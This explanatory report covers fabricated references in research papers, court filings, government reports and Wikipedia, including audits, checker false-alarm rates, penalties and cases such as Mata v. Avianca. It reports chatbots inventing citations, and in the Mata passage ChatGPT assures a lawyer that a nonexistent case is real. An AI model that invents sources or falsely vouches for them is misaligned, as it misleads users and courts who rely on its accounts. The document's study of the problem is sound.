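The rows are only roughly comparable, because the tests used different references and definitions of a fault. Each row also rests on the assumption that a checker catches complete fabrications as often as it caught the mixture of faults in that test. It may well catch them more often, but that would hardly change the last column, which depends mainly on false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct at this base rate, a checker can flag at most about 4 sound references in 1,000, and every system in the table flags far more.

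### Filters and human confirmation

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, if a search of other sources cleared 98% of the sound references among RefChecker's 5,088 flags and none of the fabrications, 38 fabrications and about 101 sound references would remain, so 27% of the remaining flags would be correct. At five minutes per flag, checking them by hand would take less than 12 hours instead of 424.

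The 98% is an assumption, and it would be too high for a second checker that relied on the same databases or the same badly parsed text. RefChecker already includes a web search, so its results may include part of this gain.

Denny and colleagues used software to check 113,588 references from papers on computing education. It linked 39,620 of these to records in the library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and picked out 1,278 whose authors seemed not to match. The researchers discarded those that the software had linked to the wrong record, which left 828. On closer inspection, 225 of these had potentially serious errors in the author list.

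The other 73,968 references had no matching record, which proves little because many of them cited works that the ACM never published. The researchers kept only the 904 that appeared to cite a computing education venue, because genuine references of that kind should have been easy to find. Another database had matches for all but 239 of the titles.

Together the two groups contained 464 candidates. People searched for each one, and a second reviewer checked those not found in the first search. They confirmed 30 as hallucinated, about 6% of the candidates. The filters had reduced the manual searching to 0.4% of the original references, but the researchers never examined some 73,000 of the unmatched references, so any fabrications among them were not counted.

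Human inspection also identified false alarms that a checker relying on the database alone would have counted as the authors' errors. Of the 828 references with apparent author mismatches, 229 were correct in the published PDF but wrong in the ACM's data. In one record, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants of the official record, and 150 cited committee reports, which people list under many different names.

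İlter's audit shows that a citation check can greatly overstate fabrication when its results aren't carefully confirmed. The first version reported that 17.0% of the citations in the 50 survey papers were "phantoms" and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. İlter then repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of PDFs, compared authors as well as titles, and examined the unresolved cases by hand. None of the 939 supposed phantoms was a fabrication. The new audit found the 13 actual fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, a rate of 0.14%. Nine of them were in papers from which the first version had extracted no references.

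## Audits of published research papers

Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 fabricated references among more than 100,000. Two audits from May 2026 each covered almost a thousand times as many references, in about 2.5 million papers that journals had published or preprint servers had accepted. (Preprints are papers that authors post online before peer review, when outside experts assess them for a journal or conference.) Both audits found a steep rise in references to works that don't exist, but they measured it differently and got very different totals.

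### 97 million biomedical references

Maxim Topaz, first author of the study of 26 models, also led an audit that *The Lancet* published as a research letter. The audit covered papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier (PMID).

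CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that the software looked up each PMID and compared the record with the title and other details in the reference. Mismatches then went through a series of filters. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Topaz's team used AI to set aside harmless differences, such as informally shortened titles. Finally, the software searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four had the work, and as an ordinary reference error if the work existed but the PMID belonged to something else.

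The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about 1 in 24,000 of the references checked. In 2023, 1 in 2,828 papers contained at least one fabricated reference. That rose to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

The precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 were probably false alarms, too few to explain a tenfold rise. The team didn't measure how many fabrications the software missed. The number could be large, because the audit left out references without a PMID. A nonexistent paper has no PMID of its own, so many fabricated references probably had none.

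About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but a 2025 paper on urinary diversion surgery had 18 among the 30 that the software could check. Each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Other papers have already cited some of these references, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

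### Subtracting ordinary errors

Zhao and colleagues instead estimated the overall rise in untraceable references, without labelling single ones. They collected 111 million references from papers dated 2020 to 2025 in four archives: arXiv, SSRN, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, and a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central. The references then went through several stages of matching:

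1. Software searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references and left 4.9%.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that probably didn't cite academic works, such as web pages. This left 2.33%.
3. The software extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%, or about 1.7 million references.
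4. A search of Google Scholar cleared any reference with a matching record, and any whose title several other papers had also cited.

The last rule is lenient, since it can clear a nonexistent work that enough papers cite.

The references that remained unmatched included real works that the databases lacked and titles that the software had garbled. Their share stayed fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the normal error rate. They subtracted it from the later rates and attributed the excess to language models. By August 2025 it had reached these levels:

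| Archive | Excess share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references in the four archives. The data ended in August, so this total assumes that the trend continued for the last four months.

The method depends on the normal error rate staying the same after 2022, and it might not have if, for example, authors began citing more reports and websites that the databases don't cover. But the excess rose in all four archives, which serve different fields and supply their references in different formats. It was also larger in subfields where authors seemed to use language models more. Zhao and colleagues estimated that use from the wording of arXiv abstracts, and its correlation with the excess was 0.441, which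 accounts for about 19% of the variation between subfields. Individual papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of machine-assisted writing also had higher error rates. The correlation doesn't prove that chatbots supplied the false references, since hurried authors might both use chatbots and neglect their references, but chatbots very likely contributed.

### Why the two totals differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained twice as many fabricated references in August 2025 alone as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Topaz's team found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% of references, at about 51 references per paper, equals nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers.

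The restriction to references with a PMID probably explains much of this gap. Topaz's filters may also have removed some fabricated references, while Zhao and colleagues' excess may include some real works that are hard to find. The true number could be anywhere between the two estimates, so the evidence for a rise is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

In both audits, the sharpest rise came in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team suggested that the lag arose because journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper. That can't be the whole explanation, because references followed the same pattern on arXiv, where papers can appear before journal publication. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause was the arrival of chatbots that search the web and compile references. But such systems invented relatively few web addresses in Rao and colleagues'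 tests, so this explanation would hold only if many more authors had started asking chatbots for references.

### From a population to one author

Suppose that 50 in every 10,000 arXiv references were untraceable before chatbots and 89 are untraceable now. (The increase of 39 matches the estimate above, but the 50 is invented.) About 39 of the 89 are then new, but we can't tell which ones from these totals. If we know nothing else about an untraceable reference, the chance that it is one of the new ones is 39/89, or 44%, so an editor who blamed a chatbot for every untraceable reference would be wrong more often than right.

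Zhao and colleagues use such probabilities to compare groups of authors. On arXiv, last-named authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those whose similar papers contained none. Small teams also had higher rates of hallucinated references than large ones. An editor who used these findings to judge a particular newcomer would repeat the mistake of treating a base rate as proof.

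Most of the problem consists of a few untraceable references in otherwise normal lists, so a few careless authors can't account for the estimate. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1 points.

### Audits checked by hand

Several smaller audits did identify individual references, usually with people confirming what the software flagged. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an audit by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker. The checker ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100. They found that 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references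 were genuine, and the other 13 were unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in other languages. Scaling up from 65 in 4,000, *Nature* estimated that more than 110,000 of the year's roughly 7 million publications contain invalid references. The estimate is rough because the sample came from five large publishers and nobody checked the papers below the top 100.

Most of the other audits concern computer science, where conferences publish much of the important research. They define a hallucinated reference differently. Russinovich and colleagues counted nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists, while *GhostCite* counted only titles nobody could find. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) studied three conferences on language technology: ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. It also counted references that resembled a real paper but had at least two key details,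 such as the title and authors, that matched no reliable source. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) counted titles that did not exist at the cited location, including reworded titles of real papers. The company GPTZero used the broadest definition, which included real papers with some invented details (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*).

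| Audit | Papers from 2025 | Share with a faulty reference |
|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS (AI) and USENIX Security | About 5%, counting only papers with two or more |
| *GhostCite* | Conferences on AI and security | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four supercomputing conferences | 3.7% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS | About 1.1% |

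Two of these audits covered NeurIPS 2025, and the one with the narrower definition found far more affected papers. Shmatko and colleagues listed 100 faulty references that a person had confirmed, but wrote that there were hundreds, so their figure is a minimum. Russinovich and colleagues called the references they flagged "likely" hallucinated. Their figure may be too high, because their checker, RefChecker, flagged about half of the sound references in a small test by Badalova and Mayr. However, false alarms alone wouldn't explain why the rate rose at several of the conferences after ChatGPT's release.

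Findings for earlier years also vary. Bienz and colleagues found no such references at the same four conferences in 2021. *GhostCite* found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024. That period began almost three years before ChatGPT was released, so some of the invalid references must have had other causes.

People rejected most of what the software flagged. In *GhostCite*, 16 people spent about a month on 2,530 flagged references and confirmed 739 as invalid. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, and manual checks confirmed a fabrication in 295. The number of flags in a paper made a big difference:

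| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 61% |
| 5 to 8 | 39 | 82% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 100% |

Fabrications tend to occur together in the same paper. If each flag independently had a 5% chance of being right, about 20% of the papers with four flags would contain a fabrication, but the actual share was three times as high. An editor with little time should start with the papers that have several flags, though checking only those would miss many fabrications, since 199 of the 295 affected papers had only one or two flags.

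### GPTZero's interest in the result

GPTZero sells both a reference checker and a style detector, so it gains customers when fabricated references make the news. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the organisers of ICLR, another AI conference, had hired GPTZero to check future submissions. GPTZero says its checker is more than 99% accurate, and its own staff confirmed the NeurIPS findings.

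The company published the references and its reasons for calling them false, so readers can check individual cases themselves. Some references are hard to defend, such as one that names its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another that names "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several with an arXiv number ending in "XXXX". Others are less clear. One cites a real paper but leaves out two authors and adds a wrong one. Another combines the title of one well-known paper with the authors, year and conference of a different one, which could happen if someone copied an old entry and changed only the title.

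The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. It suggested that an author might have described a real work to a chatbot and asked for a formatted reference. This explanation fits a garbled reference to a real paper better than a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

GPTZero also ran its style detector on the affected papers. Its chief executive, Edward Tian, said about half were probably machine-generated or involved heavy use of AI. By the company's own account, a fabricated reference did not reliably indicate who had written the rest of the paper. Checking references only in papers that sounded machine-written would have missed about half of the affected papers.

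### What reviewers and moderators missed

Zhao and colleagues compared the papers on arXiv with 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. Hallucinated references were several times as common in the rejected manuscripts, but the moderators still let through 78.8% of all such references. The researchers also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained untraceable references. The journal versions kept 85.3% of the hallucinated references.

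Neither figure measures how well people can spot a false reference. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected most of those manuscripts for other faults. The 85.3% figure leaves out preprints that journals turned down, perhaps because of their references. It may also include some real works missing from the databases, which a careful editor would have kept.

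A survey in *GhostCite* helps explain why so many faulty references get through. In it, 76.7% of respondents who review papers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them. These percentages are imprecise because the survey had only 94 valid responses. But people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true shares may well be higher.

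Editors who check references can find false ones. Naddaf and Quill describe how Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match those in published papers, then checks the suspicious ones by hand. In January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions for fake references. Grounded AI's chief executive says its tool flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published papers. He sells the tool, and journals may have rejected many of those submissions for other reasons, but the difference suggests screening stops more of these references than the bioRxiv figure implies.

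Goldman reports that NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, and that at least 50 affected papers still got through. The instruction didn't give reviewers more time to check references. The papers that Sakai and colleagues studied had about 42 references each, so checking one paper's list at five minutes per reference would take three and a half hours. Topaz told ThePrint that it is unreasonable to expect this of reviewers (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026). Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one of their automated scans at about four cents per paper, although people would still have to confirm the results.

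In these audits, software found faults that the usual process had missed. But none of the audits gave reviewers a reference list and the time to check it, so they don't show that software is better than a person who looks up the same references.

### Other sources of false references

A careful author can copy a false reference from a database. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on attacking chatbots, supposedly from the 2024 ACL conference. At least two papers cite it. In another case, databases listed a real report with a missing author or a wrong arXiv number, and hundreds of later papers repeated the wrong number. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a false reference doesn't prove the citing author used AI, though it suggests that the author never opened the source.

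A chatbot may still have invented the reference that later authors copied. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries that exist only because other papers cite them. As these accumulate, checking whether a reference exists becomes less reliable, because a search may return an entry for an invented one.

Bienz and colleagues also found a conference paper that cited a work that wasn't at the stated location. A paper with the same title was on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work, but it had empty figures and bulleted lists in place of paragraphs. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile later added 40 similar papers. A careless checker who searched the web for the title would have found this paper and accepted the reference.

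Paper mills, which sell manuscripts or authorship, are another possible source of fabricated references. Topaz's team found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal with the same two core authors. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on topics such as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills can use chatbots too, so both explanations could be true. But if a mill was involved, the named authors may not have written the paper, which changes who is responsible.

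The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac noticed that a dentistry paper contained a garbled citation of one of his preprints. The citation listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference and that it got into the draft by accident. The journal corrected the reference.

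Bienz and colleagues found their clearest trace of a chatbot in a reference to a real work. Its web address ended in "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that identifies links from ChatGPT. The citing paper's authors had disclosed using AI only for grammar. A search for nonexistent works would have missed this reference. The 38 nonexistent or reworded references had no such proof of their origin.

### Penalties and false alarms

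In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote in the announcement that if authors clearly hadn't checked such output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, banned authors can post a paper on arXiv only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. arXiv still allows authors to use AI and holds them responsible for everything they submit.

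arXiv's ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as hallucinated references or comments that a chatbot left in the text, like an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. According to CERN Courier (2026), an algorithm picks out suspect papers and readers can report others. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes the penalty, and that authors can appeal.

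A leftover chatbot comment is incontrovertible evidence of unchecked machine output. A single nonexistent reference shows that the author didn't check it, but it doesn't prove that the paper contains machine output, because the author could have copied the reference from Google Scholar. Ten invented references on the paper's exact topic would be much harder to explain as copying.

Human confirmation matters because suspicious-looking references are often real. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker, which marked seven as particularly suspicious. All seven cited real works. Most had missing DOIs, or titles that differed between versions of the same paper.

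Conferences have introduced penalties too. USENIX Security 2026 rejected 21 of its 1,181 first-round submissions without review because they cited nonexistent papers. *Is This the Real Life?* (Stringhini and Blackburn, 2026) reports this figure and lists several other conferences with similar rules. Stringhini and Blackburn, who have chaired conferences, built Hallucinator, a checker that adds a Google Scholar link to every suspected reference so that a person can look for it. ICLR 2026 also had people check the references that software flagged. GPTZero's tool flagged 9,000 of more than 700,000 references, in about 1,000 manuscripts, and the organisers rejected any manuscript in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference.

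Stringhini and Blackburn consider hallucinated references scientific misconduct, whatever the reason for them. They argue that readers can't trust the rest of a paper if its authors didn't check their references. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties and would not punish authors whose papers the ACL conferences have already accepted. They think asking for a correction is often enough when a paper has only a few such references, and they want authors to have a tool for checking their reference lists before submitting.

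The disagreement depends partly on whether papers with a false reference are less reliable in other ways, which these audits didn't measure. Springer Nature's head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that such references more often than not reflect wider problems with a paper. But he also described authors who could show that the error came from something like a translation tool and that the rest of the paper was sound. A fixed penalty would treat both kinds of paper alike. It would make more sense for a literature review, whose findings rest on the works it cites, than for an experiment with one bad reference in its introduction.

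Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The likely workload supports their doubts. At five minutes each, confirming the 3,353 hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025 would take about 280 hours. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of the real references would add about 8,600 false alarms, which would take another 700 hours. Together, these checks would occupy about six people full-time every month, so arXiv will probably catch mainly the papers with several invented references or a chatbot's comments left in the text.

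## Court filings and government reports with invented sources

arXiv's moderators have little reason to look up a paper's references, but a lawyer can win an argument by showing that the other side's cases don't exist. English and American courts rely on earlier decisions, so lawyers cite them in support of their arguments.

A case citation works much like a PMID. "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. The citation has no check digit, and an invented one often leads to a real decision about something else.

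### The first well-known case

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. According to federal judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, Mata's lawyers filed a document on 1 March citing decisions that supposedly extended the deadline. Steven Schwartz had researched and written it. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it after reviewing only the style, without reading any of the decisions. He testified that he "was basically looking for a flow."

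Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven. Castel couldn't find them either, and ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca filed what he said were copies or excerpts of eight. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. The court's clerk confirmed that the decision wasn't genuine. Its docket number and citation belonged to two other cases.

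Castel also found faults that anyone could have noticed by reading *Varghese*. The opinion begins with a claim about a man's death and then describes a passenger turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". But LoDuca had seen the text before he filed it, and testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus.

Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself without finding it. He assumed ChatGPT had access to something he didn't, perhaps an unpublished decision. When he asked whether the case was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. In late May he admitted where the cases came from, and the lawyers acknowledged that ChatGPT had invented six of them. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake decisions. He wrote that the record "would look quite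 different" if they had owned up when Avianca first questioned the cases.

An experienced judge can also believe a false citation. According to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025), Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of a California lawsuit, at first believed the citations in one filing and almost included them in an order. He then couldn't verify some of them. The law firms behind the filing had to pay $31,100.

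### Why judges don't need to know who wrote a filing

The lawyers in Mata's case admitted using ChatGPT, but judges also penalise lawyers who deny using AI or refuse to answer. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who file a document certify that they have made reasonable inquiries and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their case. An invented decision can't provide that support, so lawyers who cite one have either failed to check it or lied about it, whether or not they used AI.

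The English judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) shows how citation checks work when nobody can establish where the citations came from. A homeless man was suing Haringey council for temporary housing. In February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find five of the cases the man's barrister had cited. For one of them, *El Gendi*, the citation number belonged to a decision about a charity's business rates. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors".

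At a hearing in April, the barrister said she had copied *El Gendi* from her own list of cases, which she kept with a box of photocopies. (She later denied mentioning photocopies.) The judge, Ritchie, rejected her explanation because nobody can photocopy a case that doesn't exist. He said he was "not in a position to determine" whether she had used AI, but he was sure that her conduct was improper and unreasonable because she had cited the cases without caring whether they existed. Only his view on negligence depended partly on whether she had used AI. He ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each.

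The judges who reviewed the matter in June thought the barrister had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and lied about it in her witness statement. Both would be contempt of court, so they didn't need to choose between them. They decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and others may have failed to supervise her, but they referred her to the profession's regulator.

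The judges also noticed that the filing used the American spelling "emphasized", while her letters used the English one, and that its prose was "somewhat formulaic". These style clues suggest a chatbot, but the judges could have reached the same result without them.

The same judgment covers a second lawsuit, in which a solicitor had copied legal research from his client. The client admitted using AI tools, among other sources. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. Nobody suggested that the solicitor had used a chatbot, but the judges still blamed him for failing to check the citations.

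The judges of the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, checked every citation in two Tennessee lawyers' briefs after a footnote in the opposing brief suggested that some were illegitimate. They found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. They ordered the lawyers to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the cases. The lawyers refused, replying that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. Writing for the court in March, Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, fined them $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. He did not decide whether they had used AI. Quoting a California court, he wrote that lawyers must have personally "read and verified" every case they cite, whether it came from AI or any other source.

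One of the lawyers' citations was to a Sixth Circuit decision called *Berg v. Knox County*. The judges searched their own archive and the legal database Westlaw, and the only document they found citing such a decision was the lawyers' own brief. The Wikipedia editor who exposed the Bicholim conflict had likewise found that searching for its sources led back to the article itself.

In Nebraska, a lawyer admitted that two cases cited in a criminal appeal were fictitious but said nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the state's supreme court struck out the citations and the arguments attached to them. The court referred the lawyer for possible discipline without deciding where the cases had come from.

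Lawyers could cite fake cases before chatbots existed. The *Ayinde* judgment mentions a barrister who went to prison for 12 months after causing someone else to put a fake authority before a court. His professional regulator dealt with the matter in 2008.

### Citations that are almost real

None of these courts is known to have called a genuine decision fake, though some citations closely resembled real ones. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* describes a filing in Oregon with one "totally fake" case and one the judge called "almost real". A case with the second name existed, but a state court had decided it, not a federal one. The judge imposed no formal sanctions because the firm had taken steps to prevent a repeat.

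A similar problem arose in the Sixth Circuit, where lawyers cited "Espinosa v. United Student Aid Funds" with the parties' names reversed. Software that compared names strictly could have reported the case as invented. The judges found the real decision, but objected that it had nothing to do with the point it was cited to support.

Court procedure also protects lawyers from false accusations. Before imposing a penalty, Castel and the Sixth Circuit judges ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited. A lawyer who has cited a real case can disprove the accusation by handing over a copy.

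### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, though he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to collect every fake citation, so the case of the imprisoned barrister wouldn't qualify.

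Some of the evidence of AI use is thin. In an Australian appeal from May 2023, the judges wrote only that a man representing himself might have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. Charlotin lists the AI tool in that case as "Implied". Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found no particular language model identified in most of the incidents it analysed. According to Newsroom America, another catalogue, run by the company Axis Intelligence, listed the Nebraska case as an AI incident but accurately recorded the lawyer's denial. These collections can't show what share of fake citations comes from machines, because their compilers were looking for cases involving AI.

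Charlotin's quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 cases to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He told Robert that better models and tools were largely responsible. Part of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The total grew by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures suggest only about 700 new cases in that period. If the other 180 or so were older decisions that he found late, the counts for the latest quarters will rise too.

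These totals don't give an error rate, which would also require knowing how many filings cite cases and how many invented citations nobody noticed. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves. These litigants may rely on chatbots more than lawyers do, or check less, but lawyers may also be better at withdrawing a false citation before a judge writes about it. False alarms are even harder to count, because if an opponent doubts a citation and then finds the case, a judge usually has nothing to rule on.

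### Seven missing studies in a health report

Unlike a court filing, a government report has no opposing lawyer to check it. In May 2025 the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission, led by the US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. According to Freedman (2025), in *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist*, the 73-page report cited 522 studies.

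Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies* describes how reporters from the news outlet NOTUS spent five days checking the report's citations. Seven of the sources, or 1.3%, didn't seem to exist. The reporters also found dozens of broken links and faulty author lists, and studies whose conclusions the report had misstated.

They also contacted researchers named as authors. The report credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a study of anxiety in adolescents. Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025), a republished version of the investigation, says that she was surprised to hear of the study, though she does study mental health. Asking the supposed author is slower than searching a database, but it works even when the database is incomplete.

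Reporters found the missing studies by checking the citations, and didn't need a trace of a chatbot, such as the ChatGPT tag that Bienz and colleagues found in a link. Such a trace would be better evidence of how someone had compiled the list. The missing studies alone didn't show this, and Gizmodo asked whether the cause was AI, incompetence or dishonesty. According to Science's *Officials downplay fake citations in high-profile report on children’s health*, the White House played down the errors.

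### A book that a colleague never wrote

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. It had commissioned the report from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed problems with the report's sources.

*Law Lecturer Criticizes Deloitte's AI-Written Government Report* says that Rudge contacted a newspaper after realising that the report used his colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with their work. The report also cited *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* ten times. No such book exists, though the report named a real law professor as its author, according to DigiconAsia. BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government* adds that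 Rudge cross-checked the citations, so he probably used both his knowledge of the field and a search.

Like the readers in the style experiments, Rudge judged a text by reading it, but he judged its substance. A reference checker with good coverage of law books could also have flagged the invented book, but it would have passed the real books that the report misused. A checker can examine every report, though, while this discovery depended on a specialist happening to read one about his own subject. Specialists can also be wrong, since nobody knows every book in a field, so they should search for any book they suspect is invented.

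Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte then admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of its fee. A corrected version appeared on the department's website on the Friday before a long weekend. It left out more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The original had also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge found up to 20 false references, but counts vary, perhaps partly because some people counted the invented book once and others counted all ten references to it.

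In the new version, the authors disclosed that they had used a system based on GPT-4o. The missing book could not establish that they had used a model, and the disclosure doesn't show which passages the model wrote.

Deloitte insisted that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. The barrister in *Ayinde* had similarly argued that her legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them. Her side compared the false citations to the wrong label on a tin with the right contents. The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point". Deloitte's findings may be correct, but no one could have consulted the invented book to check a passage that relied on it.

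## Identifier checks on Wikipedia

Chris Rudge noticed the invented book in Deloitte's report because he knew the field. Mathias Schindler found machine-written text on Wikipedia while trying to correct faulty ISBNs. He described the project on 27 December 2025 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association.

### A repair tool that found chatbot text

Schindler's tool used the check digit to find broken ISBNs. A program of this kind picks out each number that an article labels as an ISBN, tests its check digit and lists the numbers that fail. It doesn't need a catalogue of real books or information about who wrote the article. A person then tries to correct each failed number by finding the cited book.

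Schindler expected mostly typing mistakes, but some of the invalid numbers led him to text that a language model had written. In his abstract for the Chaos Computer Club, he wrote that he had "accidentally built a ChatGPT detector". He then contacted the editors who had added this text without declaring where it came from. An editor's honest answer can settle whether a chatbot was involved, which the checksum can't do. People who watched the talk wrote in online summaries that many of these editors had wanted to help and hadn't understood that a chatbot might invent a source.

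Editors who are trying to help can also add an invented reference to an article that a person wrote. For example, an editor might see a statement marked "citation needed", ask a chatbot for a source and paste in the book it names. The statement itself may have been in the article for years. To find out how much of the article came from a chatbot, anyone checking it would have to look at what else the editor added with the ISBN.

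According to the same viewers, Schindler had the chatbot Claude write the program that checks the numbers. A model can write correct code for calculating check digits even if it gets them wrong when it writes a reference from memory.

The abstract doesn't give the number of ISBNs that Schindler scanned, how many failed, or how many failures led to the discovery of machine-written text, so we can't calculate the tool's precision. Such a scan also couldn't show how much of Wikipedia comes from chatbots, because it misses every article without an ISBN and every invented ISBN that happens to pass.

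### Broken ISBNs before chatbots

An editor of the German-language Wikipedia ran a similar check on a copy of the site from 11 October 2008, fourteen years before ChatGPT appeared, and found more than 1,500 problematic ISBNs. The editor's list shows how many ways people can get a number wrong:

| ISBN in the article | Likely fault | Corrected form |
|---|---|---|
| 987-3-8272-4261-7 | Someone swapped the 7 and 8 in 978 | 978-3-8272-4261-7 |
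| 3-88255-697-1 | Someone removed the 978 and kept the old check digit | 3-88255-697-8 |
| 3-7632-4520 | A digit is missing | Unknown |
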